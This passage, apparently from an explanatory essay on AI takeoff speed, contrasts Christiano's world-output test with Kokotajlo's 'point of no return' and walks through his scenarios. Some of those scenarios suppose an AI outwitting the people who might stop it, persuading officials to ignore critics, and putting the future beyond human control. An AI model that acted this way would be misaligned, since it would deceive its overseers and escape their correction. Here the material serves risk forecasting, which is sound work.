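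Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled roughly every month. This fits Davidson's guess that delays would be short in AI research. Weaker systems may therefore speed up the arrival of stronger ones before having much effect elsewhere, which would shorten W while L1 remains long.

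### Output as a measure of takeoff

These delays are a problem for Christiano's test, which compares how fast world output doubles. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. He focuses instead on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI lead to both economic growth and the point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time.

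Kokotajlo gives several ways the point of no return could come first. Winning a political struggle might be easier for AI than running factories. It could also be quicker, since growth requires new products, tests and buildings, while Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. A government could keep its best AI secret and off the market. An AI hostile to human interests might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring the few people worried about it.

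In one of his scenarios, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, which is far too expensive for replacing office workers but cheap for outwitting the people who might stop it. The AI soon puts the future beyond human control, while the economy speeds up only gradually because compute is scarce and restrictions remain. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

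In Kokotajlo's opposite scenario, companies need years to deploy each new technology. AI improves step by step, weaker systems earn large profits, and everyone is alarmed by the time a dangerous system exists. By the time robots and self-driving cars spread widely enough to raise economic growth, AI has advanced so far that growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, although people have plenty of warning.

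Kokotajlo also gives the historical example that European powers controlled the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world output only began to grow much faster around 1850. A commenter answered that growth was already unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by historical standards, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his case less than he had thought.

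Kokotajlo's scenarios are a good argument against waiting for growth as a warning. They are a weaker argument against using output to measure how abruptly AI changes the economy, which was the purpose of Christiano's test. Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by the conditions just before the point of no return, such as whether people had seen smaller failures, whether several developers had advanced AI, and how worried the public was. He admits that these conditions are hard to define precisely. When a reader suggested using the share prices of AI companies, which rise when investors expect profits, he agreed that they were much better than world output, though still not a great measure.
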